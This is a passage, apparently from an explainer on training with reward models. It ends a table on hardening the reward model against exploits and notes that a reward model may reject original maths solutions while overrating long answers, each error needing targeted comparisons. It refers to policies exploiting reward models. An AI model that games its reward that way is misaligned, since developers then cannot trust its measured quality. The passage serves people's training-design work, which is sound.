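| Effect of slightly weaker hardening | Exploits increase | Quality improves and exploits do not increase |

Signs from both columns can appear together. A reward model may reject original solutions to a mathematics problem while still overrating long answers. Strengthening or weakening the same safeguard would fix one error and worsen the other, so the developer should correct each error with comparisons that target it.
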